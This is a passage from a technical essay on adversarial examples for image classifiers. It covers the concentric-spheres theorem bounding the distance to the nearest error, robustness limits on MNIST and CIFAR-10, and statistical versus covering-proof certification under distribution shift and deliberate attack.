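A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let $q$ be the network's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

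$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof begins with all the errors in a single round cap at one pole, the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. In three dimensions, a cap with 1 per cent of the sphere's area starts at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap with 1 per cent of the area then starts at a height of $2.33\times0.045\approx0.10$, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer to the other points on average.

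Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with up to 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Where they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum.

One of the designs shows how a network can be wrong in most directions and still pass the test. It squares its hidden values instead of using ReLUs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i\alpha_iz_i^2=1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if all 500 numbers $\alpha_i$ are between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With 50 million training points, all of them were in this range. With one million, the network again made no errors on 20 million random points, although 325 of the 500 numbers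 were outside the range. (A figure caption in the paper gives 394.) The mistakes average out on a random point because it mixes all the directions, but an attacker can pick one bad direction and follow it to an error.

Testing for errors only at the held-out points would therefore miss the problem, but a bound based on certified robustness would reveal it. Attempts to verify robustness within a radius of 0.2 around random points on the inner sphere would have a very low success rate. A covering proof is infeasible, because balls centered on the inner sphere must have a radius below 0.3 to avoid the outer one, and covering the inner sphere would take more than $10^{260}$ of them.

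A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't help here either, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a random point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. The classifier therefore assigns most of the outer sphere to the wrong class. The advantage that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found depends on dense data.

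### From spheres to photographs

The theorem makes no assumption about the network, but it relies heavily on the shape of the sphere. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, while images vary much more in some directions than in others. Errors can then lie at the far end of a long direction, away from most of the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors like this for MNIST, containing 1 per cent of the images, and the average $L_2$ distance to it is 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and an average distance to its errors of only 1.3. As Gilmer and colleagues note, the geometry of MNIST would therefore allow much more robustness at about the same accuracy.

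*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) studied how the data limit robustness on real image sets. Given the share of images that a network gets wrong, it estimated the smallest share that must lie in or near the set of errors. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks made far more errors under attack than these limits require. The gap points to shortcomings in the networks or their training, although the paper allows for other causes.

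The theorem limits how far away errors on the spheres can be if there are any, but it allows a classifier to have none. The network with squared values had none after 50 million examples, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that yields a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model that treats all rotations of an input alike would have no adversarial examples on this task. These solutions exploit a known symmetry of the spheres, but nobody can write down the corresponding symmetries for photographs of cars.

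The experiment also concerns errors on the support, but many adversarial examples lie off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that, on a dataset of two circles in a 501- or 502-dimensional space, 93 per cent of successful attack directions were within 10 degrees of pointing straight away from the data. A network that makes no errors on the support can still have adversarial examples of this kind.

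### New kinds of input and deliberate attacks

The 91.1 per cent bound holds for the distribution that produced the held-out inputs. If a camera network is robust on 95 per cent of daytime images and 60 per cent of night-time ones, a test on daytime images won't reveal the lower figure. A developer who can limit how much the distribution changes can still put a lower bound on robustness for future inputs. If at least 90 per cent of them come from the old distribution, at least $0.9\times91.1\approx82$ per cent of all future inputs are robust, even if the network fails on all the others. The developer needs evidence from outside the test to support the 90 per cent figure.

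A covering proof doesn't depend on how often each kind of input occurs, so it still holds if night-time images become more common, as long as they were in the support from the start. It doesn't apply to inputs outside the verified balls, such as a new kind of road sign. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy can drop on new inputs. It takes a model that matches images with text, adapts it to one set of classes, then tests it on others. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy fell from 60 per cent on the original classes to 39 per cent on the new ones, and accuracy under attack fell from 27 to 16 per cent.

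The statistical bound allows for the worst change of up to $\varepsilon$ to an input, but it assumes that the input is drawn at random. An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one for which the verifier found no proof. If 5 per cent of images lack a proof, trying a few dozen will usually turn one up. A covering proof of radius $r+\varepsilon$ prevents this, because it holds for every starting image in the support.

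Neither argument rules out attacks that change an input by more than $\varepsilon$. Rotating a photograph slightly or putting a sticker on a road sign can change many pixel values by much more than 8/255 while leaving the true label obvious to a person. The resulting image may be outside both the support and every verified ball, where the network could give any label.
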